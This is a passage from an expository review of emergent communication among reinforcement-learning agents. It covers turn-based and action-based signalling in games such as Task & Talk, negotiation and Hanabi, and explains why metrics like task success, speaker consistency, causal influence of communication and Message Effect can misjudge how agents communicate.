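J* is the lowest achievable control cost, and V is the extra cost the controller is allowed for communication. G is the weight on the controller's effort, Ψ is the variance of the random disturbances, and B is the strength of the controller's influence on the system. If V is 0, so is the capacity. When effort carries no weight (G = 0), a 10% increase in control cost allows about 0.07 bits per step, or one bit every 14 or 15 steps. Doubling the cost allows half a bit per step, and one bit per step requires four times the original cost.

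In systems with several quantities to control, however, Chen and Gündüz find that the capacity can be infinite if the controller can vary its inputs in some direction without penalty. Waiting also carried no penalty in the fruit and tools game, but to use their turn-based code the players sometimes had to pick with incomplete information, because otherwise continuing could not be informative.

In these studies, the sender's message is unrelated to its task. In a cooperative task, a signal may help the partner enough to make up for any harm to the sender's own performance. *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) examines this in a system that a leader and a follower control together. Only the leader knows the target, and the two have no message channel. The leader adds a small signal to its control inputs, and the follower estimates the target from how the system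 moves. A stronger signal worsens the leader's own control but lets the follower help sooner. In simulations, the total cost came close to a lower bound calculated for agents that could communicate explicitly.

Chen and Gündüz trace the idea to a 1968 control problem by Hans Witsenhausen, in which one controller can act to make the system's state easier for another to infer. In their system, the leader can refine its signal step by step because both agents keep acting.

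## What else have agents used in place of message content?

The agents in the fruit and tools game signalled by continuing when their messages could not get through. In a question-and-answer game with an open message channel, the round in which a symbol arrived became part of its meaning. In a negotiation game, offers apparently came to serve as a code. The card game Hanabi has no message channel, so its players have to communicate through their moves.

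### Task & Talk

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) pairs a questioner with an answerer in a game named Task & Talk. The answerer sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. The questioner can't see the object and has the task of finding two of its properties, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. The questioner then names the two values. Both agents score 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

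The answerer does not know the task and the questioner does not know the object, but with 64 symbols each, the agents managed without real questions. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers to identify the whole object, and the questioner then reported the properties the task called for. Two answers drawn from 64 symbols can form 4,096 pairs, far more than the agents needed, and some objects had several pairs. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1.

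This is an opaque codebook, and turns play no part in it. The agents were right every time on the objects they had trained with. On objects held back from training, they got both values right only 25.6% of the time, because their codebook had no agreed entries for new combinations. (A questioner guessing blindly would get both right about 6% of the time.)

Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner to three symbols, one for each property, and the answerer to 12, one for each value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and its second followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then used its two answers together to distinguish 16 combinations of two values. The second answer meant nothing without the first, and a 1 meant something different in each round. In such a code, a first-round 1 might stand for a group of four colour-and-shape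 combinations, while a second-round 1 picks out one member of the group indicated by the first answer.

The questioner cannot interpret an answer without knowing which round it came from, so position in the dialogue is part of the code. But neither agent could convey anything through position alone, because every dialogue had exactly two rounds and neither agent could skip or add one. Two different answers can come in only two orders, so their order can add at most one bit to what the symbols convey. If the channel were blocked, the questioner would learn nothing about the object. The Tool Player, by contrast, could choose whether there would be another turn.

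Planer and Godfrey-Smith's condition for syntax is easy to meet. The round-dependent code met it because order mattered, even though the agents had no separate symbols for "red" or "square" that they could recombine. They succeeded with only 38.5% of new objects. When Kottur and colleagues removed the answerer's memory and cut its vocabulary to four symbols, each answer to a given question meant the same thing in every round, and success with new objects rose to 74.4%.

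### Offers as a code in a negotiation game

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents more ways to act in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. Two agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent has its own hidden values, from 0 to 10, for a single pepper, cherry and strawberry. The agents take turns either accepting their partner's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new one, which they can send with a message of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. If the agents reach the turn limit without a deal, both get nothing.

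Suppose that *i* lists the items in the pool, *p* lists what agent A has proposed to keep, and *u* lists an agent's values. If agent B accepts, the rewards are

R_A = u_A · p and R_B = u_B · (i − p)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Selfish agents each learn from their own reward, while the agents that Cao and colleagues call prosocial learn from the sum of the two.

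In one game between prosocial agents, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. These were worth 1, 7 and 9 each to A, and 7, 0 and 10 to B. At first, A proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry, for a combined reward of 72. After a message from B, A gave up the strawberry, which raised the total to 73, the highest possible. Neither agent could see the other's proposals, so B's message probably prompted the change.

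Cao and colleagues could close the message channel, hide the proposals, or do both. A hidden proposal still determined the division if the partner accepted it. In the main experiments, they drew the turn limit at random from 4 to 10 so that agent A could not wait until the last turn to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They also report results with a fixed limit of 10. The table gives the total reward as a fraction of the maximum.

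| Agents | What they could exchange | Reward, random limit | Turns, random limit | Reward, ten-turn limit | Turns, ten-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Nothing | 0.95 | 2.27 | 0.85 | 3.30 |
| Prosocial | Messages | 0.99 | 3.71 | 0.95 | 4.56 |
| Prosocial | Proposals | 0.93 | 3.10 | 0.96 | 9.06 |
| Selfish | Nothing | 0.77 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 7.90 |
| Selfish | Messages | 0.75 | 5.36 | 0.74 | 4.29 |

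When the turn limit was random, prosocial agents that saw only each other's proposals did slightly worse than agents that exchanged nothing. With ten full turns they did better, scoring 0.96 against 0.85. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were learning to use proposals as a code. Only the accepted proposal affects the reward, so an agent can use the earlier ones to tell its partner what it values. The researchers compare this to bridge, where players bid both to compete in the auction and to tell their partners something about their hands.

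The scores alone are weak support for this reading. The proposal agents improved by only 0.03 with the longer limit, while the agents that exchanged nothing fell by 0.10, so most of the gap comes from the comparison group doing worse. The length of the games is better evidence, because agents with a shared reward have nothing to negotiate, yet these kept exchanging proposals for about nine of the ten turns. Cao and colleagues did not train a probe on the proposals, so it is unclear what the code contained.

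If the proposals were a code, it consisted of actions. The agents needed turns to make more proposals, but nothing indicates that the number of turns was itself a signal. Counting turns would also have been difficult because, as Cao and colleagues describe the network, its inputs on each turn are the pool, the agent's own values, and the partner's latest message and proposal, and it keeps no internal state from earlier turns. Even so, selfish agents that could see proposals played an average of 9.99 turns when the limit was ten, so they had some way of detecting that the end was near. The proposals may have served as a clock, or the networks may have had an input that the description leaves out.

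### Selfish agents that talked longer

Selfish agents with only a message channel mostly repeated a single symbol, regardless of what was in the pool. With the random limit, they earned 0.75 of the maximum, no better than the 0.77 earned with no exchange. A pair can get close to these scores without negotiating. Giving every item to one agent earns about 73% of the maximum, because an item is worth 5 to an agent on average and the higher of two agents' values averages about 6.8.

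Cao and colleagues also trained probes to predict each agent's hidden values from the messages and the pool. With no information, a probe was right 20% of the time. For selfish agents, it was right 21% of the time about A's values and 25% about B's. For prosocial agents, the figures were 26% and 81%. The prosocial agents had taken different roles. A's messages carried almost no information, while B described its values and A used that description to find a good way to split the pool.

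However, the selfish agents with a message channel took more turns than those without one, 5.36 against 3.00. The published results don't show that the agents used the number of turns as a code, although Lazaridou and Baroni later cited this study when they wrote about turn counting. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the length of a game depended on the agents' values, or whether either agent responded to it. If the extra turns carried any information, it did not raise the total reward. With the ten-turn limit, the agents with messages took fewer turns than those without.

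The games without any exchange seem to have followed a fixed routine. Their length had a standard deviation of only 0.13 turns, so almost every game must have lasted three turns. That would happen if A opened, B made a proposal and A accepted it unseen. The extra turns in the games with messages could reflect less settled behaviour, since Cao and colleagues found that which of those agents took everything kept switching during training.

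In the table, selfish agents with the ten-turn limit earned 0.74 with messages and 0.23 without. If their messages were as repetitive in this setting as in the symbol counts that Cao and colleagues published, the content is unlikely to explain the gap. The arrival of a symbol might explain it, because an agent that receives one can tell that its partner has already moved, as in the fruit and tools game. Cao and colleagues did not make the comparison needed to test this.

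### Why did the selfish agents not communicate?

Cao and colleagues suggest that the selfish agents' interests were too far apart for cheap talk to be useful. They add that repeated games might help, because a player could punish a partner for misleading messages. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) dispute this account in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They show that agents with separate rewards can learn to communicate. In their simplest game, the receiver chooses a point on a circle, and the sender and receiver each prefer a different point. The messages carried more information when the two preferred points were closer together, and communication became negligible only when the points were about 120 degrees apart.

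Noukhovitch and colleagues then rebuilt the negotiation game and consulted the original researchers, but could not reproduce the result for selfish agents with messages. In their version, the first player dominated with or without a message channel. To find out why, they replaced the free symbols with a choice to show or hide each of the three numbers in an agent's proposal. Showing all three should be easy to learn, and the second player did appear to share its proposals, but the first player hid everything. The first player earned less when both could see proposals, so Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that it had learned not to communicate, rather than failed to learn how.

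In another version of the game, a player accepted a proposal by repeating the one its partner had just made, instead of taking a separate action. Both players did badly without a message channel. They did better with one, although training remained somewhat unstable and the total reward was low.

The test with hidden numbers is persuasive about the rebuilt game, but less so about the original. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the second player dominated without a channel and lost that dominance when the channel was opened. An agent that could protect its advantage by staying uninformative should have kept it. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and regard their own results as more plausible. It is still unclear why the original agents behaved as they did, and neither study examines whether they learned anything from how long a game lasted.

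### Moves as messages in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. Its 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order within its colour, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding.

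A hint in Hanabi has literal content, but a partner can also learn from why the player chose it over the alternatives. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, notes that every action in the game can communicate in this second way. The Fruit Player reasoned the same way when it learned about a tool from the Tool Player's decision to continue.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this reasoning into the training method. After each action, the agents update a shared estimate of the hidden cards by ruling out any hand with which the player would have acted differently. The agents invented conventions that are not in the rules of Hanabi. For example, when one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its own newest card on the next move in over 80% of cases. Foerster and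 colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agents' information about the cards came from such conventions. Pairs averaged 24.17 points.

Such conventions are difficult to learn because agents try out random actions during training. Suppose an agent's policy is to continue in one of two equally likely situations and stop in the other. If it chooses at random between the two actions a fifth of the time, it will take the wrong one a tenth of the time. A partner that sees it continue can then be only 90% sure of the situation. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by showing partners, during training, both the action an agent took and the one it would have taken without the random choice. After training the two are the same, so the agents no longer need the extra information.

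*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Implicit Channel Protocol, which lets agents send messages through their moves. It sets aside "scouting actions", which mainly reveal information and whose other effects on the game, if any, are all the same. Hints in Hanabi qualify because each uses up one token. A fixed table matches every possible message to a hint, so an agent sends a message by giving the matching hint, and its partners look up that hint to read the message. The agents learn which messages to send and how to act on the ones they receive. In one version they start with a random table, and in another they first train with an ordinary message channel and then transfer their messages to hints.

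All the players see every hint, so one hint can carry a different message to each partner. Suppose an agent wants to send 3, 5 and 6 to its three partners, using the numbers 0 to 7. It adds them up to get 14, subtracts 8 to stay within the range, and gives the hint that stands for 6. Each partner can see the other two partners' hands and follows the same rules, so it can work out their messages. The first partner works out 5 and 6, subtracts their total, 11, from 6 to get −5, and adds 8 to recover its own message, 3. The trick comes from puzzles in which people deduce the colour of their own hats.

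With this addition, Wang and colleagues report an average of 24.91 points in four-player games and a perfect score in 91% of them, compared with 23.81 points and 41% for Hu and Foerster's method. Their results come from the best of several training runs. A program that combined a hand-designed hat code with search had already averaged 24.96. Much of the performance is therefore due to a code that people designed, although the agents still had to learn what was worth sending.

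*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, gives the trade-off between acting well and signalling as one reason why agents that communicate through actions often do worse than agents with explicit messages. Hints largely avoid this trade-off, since choosing one hint over another uses no extra token. But their literal content still has some value. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the table and retrained only the agents' play, the agents scored better with some of the new tables.

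### A Hanabi code made of delays

The Hanabi agents that come closest to using a turn-based code were programmed by hand to use it rather than learning it. In *Wait a Second* (Eger and Gruss, 2019), agents tell a partner what to do by how long they wait before moving. Each turn has ten time slots of 4 milliseconds. The first five mean "play" and the last five mean "discard", and each group has one slot for each of the partner's five cards. The delay therefore conveys up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per turn.

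The simplest version averaged 19.4 points. It often lost points when both agents held the same playable card and each told the other to play it. A more careful version averaged 23.2 points. It avoids playing a card immediately after its partner has played one, and instead gives a random hint, which the partner ignores. With 40 milliseconds per turn, about 1.5% of messages went wrong. When Eger and Gruss cut the turn time to 10 milliseconds, 47% went wrong and the simple version's average fell to 5.1.

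In the fruit and tools game, a player could avoid signalling "continue" only by ending the game. A Hanabi agent, by contrast, can combine any of the ten delays with any move, and its partner still gets a turn. Eger and Gruss discuss whether signalling through delays is cheating. The printed rules seem to limit communication to hints, but they also let players set their own rules about it. People give away information by hesitating anyway.

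### Position, action or nothing

Sometimes agents need no substitute for messages. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports that when two simulated humanoid robots were rigidly joined, a learned code, a hand-designed symbol and a channel giving perfect information all scored within 0.001 of silence. Messages helped when the robots shared an object but were less tightly connected and could not both see the target. The rigidly joined robots may have had nothing useful to tell each other, so the first result does not prove that they were signalling through the physical connection.

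The table compares what carried the information in each game. Of the learned codes, only the one in the fruit and tools game is known to have depended on an agent choosing to prolong the game.

| Game and agents | What carried the information | Role of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Task & Talk, 64 symbols | Symbols | None |
| Task & Talk, 12 answer symbols | Symbols and their position | The round number was needed to read a symbol |
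| Negotiation, prosocial, messages only | Mainly the second player's symbols | No known signal |
| Negotiation, prosocial, proposals only, ten turns | Probably actions, in the form of proposals | More turns allowed more proposals |
| Negotiation, selfish, messages only | Nothing that the probes could find in the symbols | Longer games with a random limit, but no known signal |
| Hanabi, learned conventions or a fixed table | Actions, mainly the choice of hint | None needed beyond alternating moves |
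| Hanabi, hand-written delays | Time before a move | The delay was the signal |
| Fruit and tools, blocked channel with memory | The action of continuing | Another turn was the signal |

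## Why does task success not show how agents communicate?

A success rate combines the different ways two agents can earn a shared score. They can use what each already knows without any exchange, as the Tool Player does when it picks the tool that suits most fruits. They can also learn from each other's turns or messages. To measure how much messages contribute, researchers usually train a second group of agents without a channel and subtract its score. This works only if the channel adds nothing except the content of the symbols, but in a game with several turns, it can also let agents signal through the number of turns they take.

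Lowe and colleagues found in a 2019 review that every paper they surveyed reported either task completion or the reward gained by adding a communication channel. Later papers still rely on such measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by how much reward rises when communication is enabled, and *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) treats a drop in success after removing messages as evidence of a causal link.

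An open channel can lengthen a game because it gives agents a reason to continue. In the fruit and tools game without memory, it raised the average length from 0.51 turns to 2.16, and each extra turn gives agents another choice between continuing and stopping. The channel can also affect what agents work out on their own, because a network with memory processes its own input again on each extra turn, and agents that train under different conditions may learn to act better.

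Even if nothing else changes, the effects of removing each sign separately may not add up to the effect of removing both. Suppose the sexton shows one lantern for land and two for sea, and also stays in the tower for one turn or two to match. Revere can read either sign, so removing only the lanterns or only the timing doesn't lower success, but removing both lowers it from 100% to 50%. Testing the removal of one sign at a time would therefore put each sign's contribution at zero.

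### What the four scores add up to

Bouchacourt and Baroni's four conditions allow five comparisons. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Familiar fruits | New fruits |
|---|---|---|
| Channel and memory against neither | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Opening the channel, memory off | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Opening the channel, memory on | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Adding memory, channel blocked | 3.7 | 3.7 |
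| Adding memory, channel open | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Task success is 12.6 points higher in the best condition than in the weakest, but messages don't account for the whole difference. Among agents that keep their memory, blocking messages lowers task success by 8.9 points. Memory adds the other 3.7 points when no message can get through, and in that condition the agents were passing information by continuing or stopping.

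If the contributions of knowledge, memory and messages simply added up, agents with both a memory and a channel would score an impossible 100.6% (84.8 + 3.7 + 12.1). They actually score 97.4%. Some of the overlap may be real, because a message can give a partner the same information as a decision to continue. Some of it comes from the ceiling at 100%. Memory adds 3.7 points when the channel is blocked and 0.5 when it is open, but the contrast is much smaller when measured as the share of errors removed, which is about 24% with the channel blocked and 16% with it open.

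The 3.7 points may come partly from the extra passes over an agent's own input, so they do not measure the effect of the turn-based code. Bouchacourt and Baroni still found turn-based strategies in games where messages were available, so the 0.5 points do not show that turns hardly mattered there. In those games, memory also lets an agent recall earlier symbols. The standard errors of the two averages combine to about 0.34 points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

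The four scores also come from different pairs of agents, each trained in its own condition. The 8.9-point gap is between pairs that learned to play with messages and pairs that learned without them. A pair that already relied on messages might lose more than 8.9 points if the messages suddenly stopped, because it would have had no chance to learn a substitute.

### A baseline can be too low or too diluted

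The subtraction also depends on how well the agents without a channel perform. In one of the robot tasks in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. Agents trained without a channel scored 0.000, while agents with a learned code scored 0.983. But a simple hand-written controller that uses no messages scored 0.242, about what a vehicle would get by guessing the sector. The agents without a channel did worse than this because they had learned a bad habit during training. The learned code therefore improves the score by 0.740 over the controller, compared with 0.983 over those agents.

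Averaging success across different decisions can also make messages look less useful than they are. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents made one decision about their own state and another about their partner's. They got the first right 97.5% of the time with or without messages, but could not solve the second without them.

The same problem affects the fruit and tools game. A Tool Player that always picks the more useful tool is already right in nearly 85% of games, so messages can improve the result in only about 15%. If the designers had chosen tools that were equally useful on average, the same messages would have appeared to help far more.

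### A perfect score with two different codes

Perfect success does not show that partners use their symbols in the same way, either. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents played a two-state signalling game and swapped roles. The sender saw a red or green state, and the receiver opened or closed a switch. They shared only the signal and the reward, so the sender never saw which action the receiver took, and neither knew which action suited which state.

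After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward. But the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal in only 49% of rounds. The two agents almost always agreed in about 40% of the 1,000 runs, and almost never agreed in another 40%. In the pairs that almost never agreed, agent A might send "x" for red while agent B sent "x" for green. Each agent had learned to read the other's code correctly, so the mismatch did not lower their reward.

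When a third agent joined, pairs with a shared code adapted, but mismatched pairs generally did not. The average reward after another 10,000 rounds was 0.80 out of 1. Three agents that trained together from the start, with every pair allowed to interact, agreed 98% of the time. The third agent had to interpret both of the others with a single rule, which pushed those two toward the same code.

### Messages that revealed plans nobody needed

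In the experiments so far, task success is weak evidence about the agents' messages. Conversely, Lowe and colleagues showed that messages can look informative but contribute nothing to success.

The experiments used matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Each agent has its own rewards, so their interests only partly overlap, and both agents can see both sets of rewards. One agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol, and the other replies with a symbol. Then both act at the same time. In the smallest game each agent has two actions, so the table has four cells. The larger games have four or eight actions per agent. The agents have 4, 6 or 10 symbols, depending on the size of the game. Each agent sends one symbol and takes one action, so the number of turns cannot carry information.

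When the table of rewards stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, each agent settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new rewards at random for every round, which made a partner's next move harder to predict and seemed to give the agents a reason to announce their moves.

To see whether they did, the researchers calculated speaker consistency, a measure of how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action:

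SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a, and p(a) and p(m) are the separate shares for the action and the message. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so every logarithm is 0 and the speaker consistency is 0. With natural logarithms and two actions, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. For example, an agent with two symbols and two equally likely actions has a speaker consistency of 0.19 if its symbol matches its action 80% of the time.

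The agents in the smallest game scored 0.202, and one of them clearly signalled what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes, one at a time. In the first, they scrambled the messages, so each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. In the second, they stopped training the part of the network that chose messages. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

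| Training | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Speaker consistency, 4 actions | Speaker consistency, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 1.43 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 1.42 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message choice untrained | 0.171 | 1.39 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 1.41 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages is the most informative change. It kept them from influencing a partner, so the agents had nothing to gain by announcing their plans. Their messages still revealed almost as much about those plans as before, and the reward barely changed.

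The cause was the design of the network, in which an agent's actions and messages both came from the same internal layers. For the agent to choose good actions, the last of these layers has to arrange the inputs so that a simple linear rule can separate rounds that call for different actions. The message output also applies a linear rule to this layer, so even with random weights it tends to produce different symbols for those rounds. When actions and messages came from separate networks, the relationship between them nearly vanished in the smallest and largest games and fell by about three quarters in the middle one.

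The announcements might still have been useful by accident. Lowe and colleagues tested this by training a probe to predict an agent's action from what its opponent could see. The predictions were almost as accurate without the message, because the reward table already provided the same information.

The same pattern appeared with another learning algorithm and a memory of the previous five rounds. The researchers say this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a frequent design, but they do not claim that the failure is common. The agents could also see the reward table, which made it unusually easy to do without messages. They would have more reason to listen to each other in a game where each agent has essential private information.

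### The causal influence of communication

Speaker consistency concerns only the sender, so Lowe and colleagues proposed a second measure for the receiver, the causal influence of communication, or CIC. For a single game, it is

CIC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

with p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) × π₂(m | o₂). The sum looks the same, but a is now the receiver's action. π₂(m | o₂) is the probability that the sender chooses m given what it observes. π₁(a | o₁, m) is the probability that the receiver chooses a given its own observation and m. The researchers hold the game fixed, feed the receiver each possible symbol in turn, and record how its probabilities change. Then they average the result over 1,000 games.

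It is important to compare messages with replies separately for each game. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. In half the games the best reply to "action 1" is action 1, and in the other half it is action 2. If we pooled all the games, the announcements and replies would look unrelated, even though every reply depended on the announcement.

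If the message makes no difference, the formula gives 0. The lowest values that Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols available. Lowe and colleagues describe them as the values when changing the message has no effect, but do not explain why they are not 0. Most likely, they averaged p(a) over the M possible messages instead of summing it as the formula does. That would make p(a) too small by a factor of M and raise every result by exactly ln M.

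The offset makes the average in the smallest game, 1.408, look much larger than the speaker consistency of 0.202. The average was only 0.022 above the floor of 1.386, and that excess is about 3% of the maximum for two actions. In the two larger games, the excess was 0.005 and less than 0.001. The value was within 2% of the floor in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

The influence of messages can fall while task success rises. *Mastering emergent language* (Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni, 2019) paired a new agent with an experienced guide. The newcomer had to carry out instructions in a grid world, such as putting a green box next to a green ball, and the guide's two-symbol messages helped it learn much faster. But on almost every level, the causal influence of those messages declined during training as the newcomer learned to manage without them. The success rate at the end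 of training would therefore be a poor measure of how much the messages had helped.

CIC can be low even when the receiver relies on its partner's messages. Bouchacourt and Baroni point out that the measure weights each message by how often the sender uses it. If a sender says "u" 99% of the time and "v" otherwise, and the receiver always repeats what it hears, the receiver depends on the message completely, but the CIC is only 0.056.

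The one-step version also misses delayed effects. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends it to several steps:

CIC(x) = H(a | x′) − H(a | x)

H is the uncertainty about the receiver's next action, x is the history of the game so far, and x′ is the same history without the messages. The difference between H given x′ and H given x measures how much the messages help predict the action. Since x′ still contains the agent's observations and actions at every step, the number of turns can be counted from it. The difference therefore excludes anything the receiver learned from the turn count.

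### Is a gain in reward enough?

Despite their warnings, Lowe and colleagues call a higher reward after adding a communication channel a "sufficient indicator" of both positive signalling and positive listening. They reason that if the channel improves the result, agents must be using it to send information that affects behaviour.

If adding a channel raises the reward, that shows positive listening in the matrix games, where agents get the same turns with or without the channel and only the symbols can make a difference. The same is true when a sender gives a receiver a single message of fixed length. But a channel can also bring extra turns. Without the channel, the sexton never gets to signal and Revere guesses, so the pair succeeds half the time. With it, the sexton can always show a single lantern and signal by the number of turns, which raises success to 100% without any positive listening.

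A gain in task success could still count as evidence that agents communicate if the number of turns is treated as part of the channel. But it would not be evidence that they communicate through the content of their messages, which is what researchers normally want to show.

The fruit and tools game avoids the worst of this problem because blocking the channel leaves the turns in place. But when the channel is open, the arrival of any symbol still shows that the partner has already moved. Even if agents always sent the symbol 7, a Fruit Player without memory could use it to follow the round-end rule. Some of the 12.1 points that agents without memory gained from an open channel could in principle have come from a symbol's arrival rather than its content.

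Such a Fruit Player would even meet the formal definition of positive listening, because it behaves differently when it receives a 7 than when it receives a blank. Bouchacourt and Baroni have separate evidence that the choice of symbol mattered in their game, but they could not have shown this from the scores alone.

Agents can also communicate without improving at the task. They may reach the same reward through a convention that needs no messages, as Lowe and colleagues note, or they may fail to find a code that would have helped. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, two simulated arms shared an object. Agents with a learned code scored 0.562, which was not reliably better than the 0.494 scored by silent agents. A hand-designed code with the same four symbols scored 0.936.

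### Why silencing trained agents also misleads

One test of communication is to set every message between a trained pair of agents to zero and see whether success falls. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, repeats the warning of Lowe and colleagues that this does not adequately measure how useful communication is. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so success may fall even if the messages contained no information.

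Suppose a network chooses between two tools by adding three numbers: 0.5 for a hard fruit or −0.5 for a soft one, a constant −1, and 1 whenever the symbol 7 arrives. If the total is positive, it picks tool 2, which is right for hard fruits. Otherwise it picks tool 1, which is right for soft ones. Its partner always sends 7, so the last two numbers cancel and the network is right every time. With the messages set to zero, the total is −0.5 or −1.5, so the network always picks tool 1, and success drops to 50% if half the fruits are hard. The symbol never conveyed anything about the fruit or the tools, but the network depended on it as a constant.

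Bouchacourt and Baroni considered whether their agents might use the placeholder symbol in this way. They found that changing the symbol had little effect on what agents whose channel was blocked did next.

Silencing messages can also fail to reveal that agents use them. If the sexton signals with both lanterns and timing, and Revere falls back on the timing when the tower stays dark, removing the lanterns will not change the score.

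Lowe and colleagues recommend training one group with the channel and another without it from the start, so that no network receives an input it has never seen. But agents that train without messages can find another way to exchange information, as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did when they had a memory. The comparison therefore measures how much better agents perform with a channel than agents that have learned to do without one. This difference can be much smaller than the drop in performance if an existing pair lost its messages.

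## Which tests can detect a turn-based code?

Success scores cannot reveal a turn-based code, so researchers need tests that examine individual decisions. Bouchacourt and Baroni designed one for the fruit and tools game, but it measures the effect of symbols, so it reads close to zero when agents communicate only by continuing. A better approach is to check whether the number of turns depends on what an agent privately knows, then change that number to see whether the partner reacts. Nobody appears to have run either test on agents that learned a turn-based code, although security researchers have long used similar tests to find out whether a computer's timing leaks secrets.

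### Message Effect

Bouchacourt and Baroni ask what a listener would have done if the speaker had sent a different symbol. Suppose agent A continues and sends the symbol m. On the next turn, agent B makes a choice (tool 1, tool 2 or continue) and produces a symbol of its own. If z stands for B's choice and symbol together, the Message Effect is

ME = Σ_z p(z | m) log [p(z | m) / p̃(z)]

Here p(z | m) is the probability that B responds with z after receiving m, and p̃(z) is the unweighted average of that probability over all the symbols A could have sent. The result is 0 if B responds the same way to every symbol, and it rises as B's response to m differs more from its responses to the others.

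The researchers estimate this in four steps:

1. Draw ten responses from B's probabilities after the real symbol.
2. Draw ten replacement symbols at random and give each to B, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. For each response from the first step, average its probability over the replacements.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio between its real probability and that average, then average over the ten responses.

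The Message Effect weights all symbols equally, whereas the causal influence of communication weights each symbol by how often the speaker sends it. In the earlier example, where a listener repeats a speaker's "u" or "v", the causal influence was low because the speaker hardly ever said "v". The Message Effect in that example is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever symbol the speaker sends.

A game counts as bilateral communication if each agent sends at least one message with an effect above 0.1. Bouchacourt and Baroni considered using the average effect in untrained agents as the threshold, but it was almost zero. They also considered the average in trained agents, but this would have penalised pairs that influenced each other strongly. They therefore chose 0.1 by judgement. The table shows their results with familiar fruits.

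| Message channel | Memory | Effect of Fruit Player's messages | Effect of Tool Player's messages | Games with bilateral communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Off | 0.133 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Blocked | On | 0.11 | 0.064 | 3.8% |
| Open | Off | 5.0 | 3.9 | 88% |
| Open | On | 3.0 | 1.8 | 78% |

These numbers are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring information. With ten symbols, the formula cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.3 (or 3.3 with base-2 logarithms), because the real symbol contributes at least a tenth of the average. Some reported values are higher, most likely because ten random draws miss the real symbol about 35% of the time.

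### Why Message Effect misses a turn signal

The agents with a memory and a blocked channel used turn-based strategies, yet their messages had effects close to zero. Under the round-end rule, the Tool Player informs its partner by continuing, but its messages had an average effect of 0.064.

The calculation holds the decision to continue fixed, along with the listener's input and memory. It applies only to turns on which the speaker continued, and the speaker also continues in every alternative it includes. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a symbol, but it leaves out the information in the round-end rule, which lies in the difference between continuing and picking. If the Tool Player had picked, the game would have ended and the Fruit Player would have had no response to measure.

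Message Effect can still give an indirect clue to a turn-based code. With the channel open, adding memory lowered the effect of the Fruit Player's messages from 5.0 to 3.0 and the share of bilateral games from 88% to 78%. Bouchacourt and Baroni attribute the decline to turn-based schemes, which they also saw in these games. But an agent with memory can store a symbol and act on it two turns later, and Message Effect would miss this because it covers only the next turn. Games with memory were also longer, so the average may include more messages that hardly mattered. Delayed reactions might explain the fall in bilateral communication too, but longer games cannot, because extra turns give each agent more chances to pass the threshold.

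### Tests aimed at turns

The next table lists tests that could provide more direct evidence. No published study appears to have tried the tests marked "proposal" on learned turn-based codes.

| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
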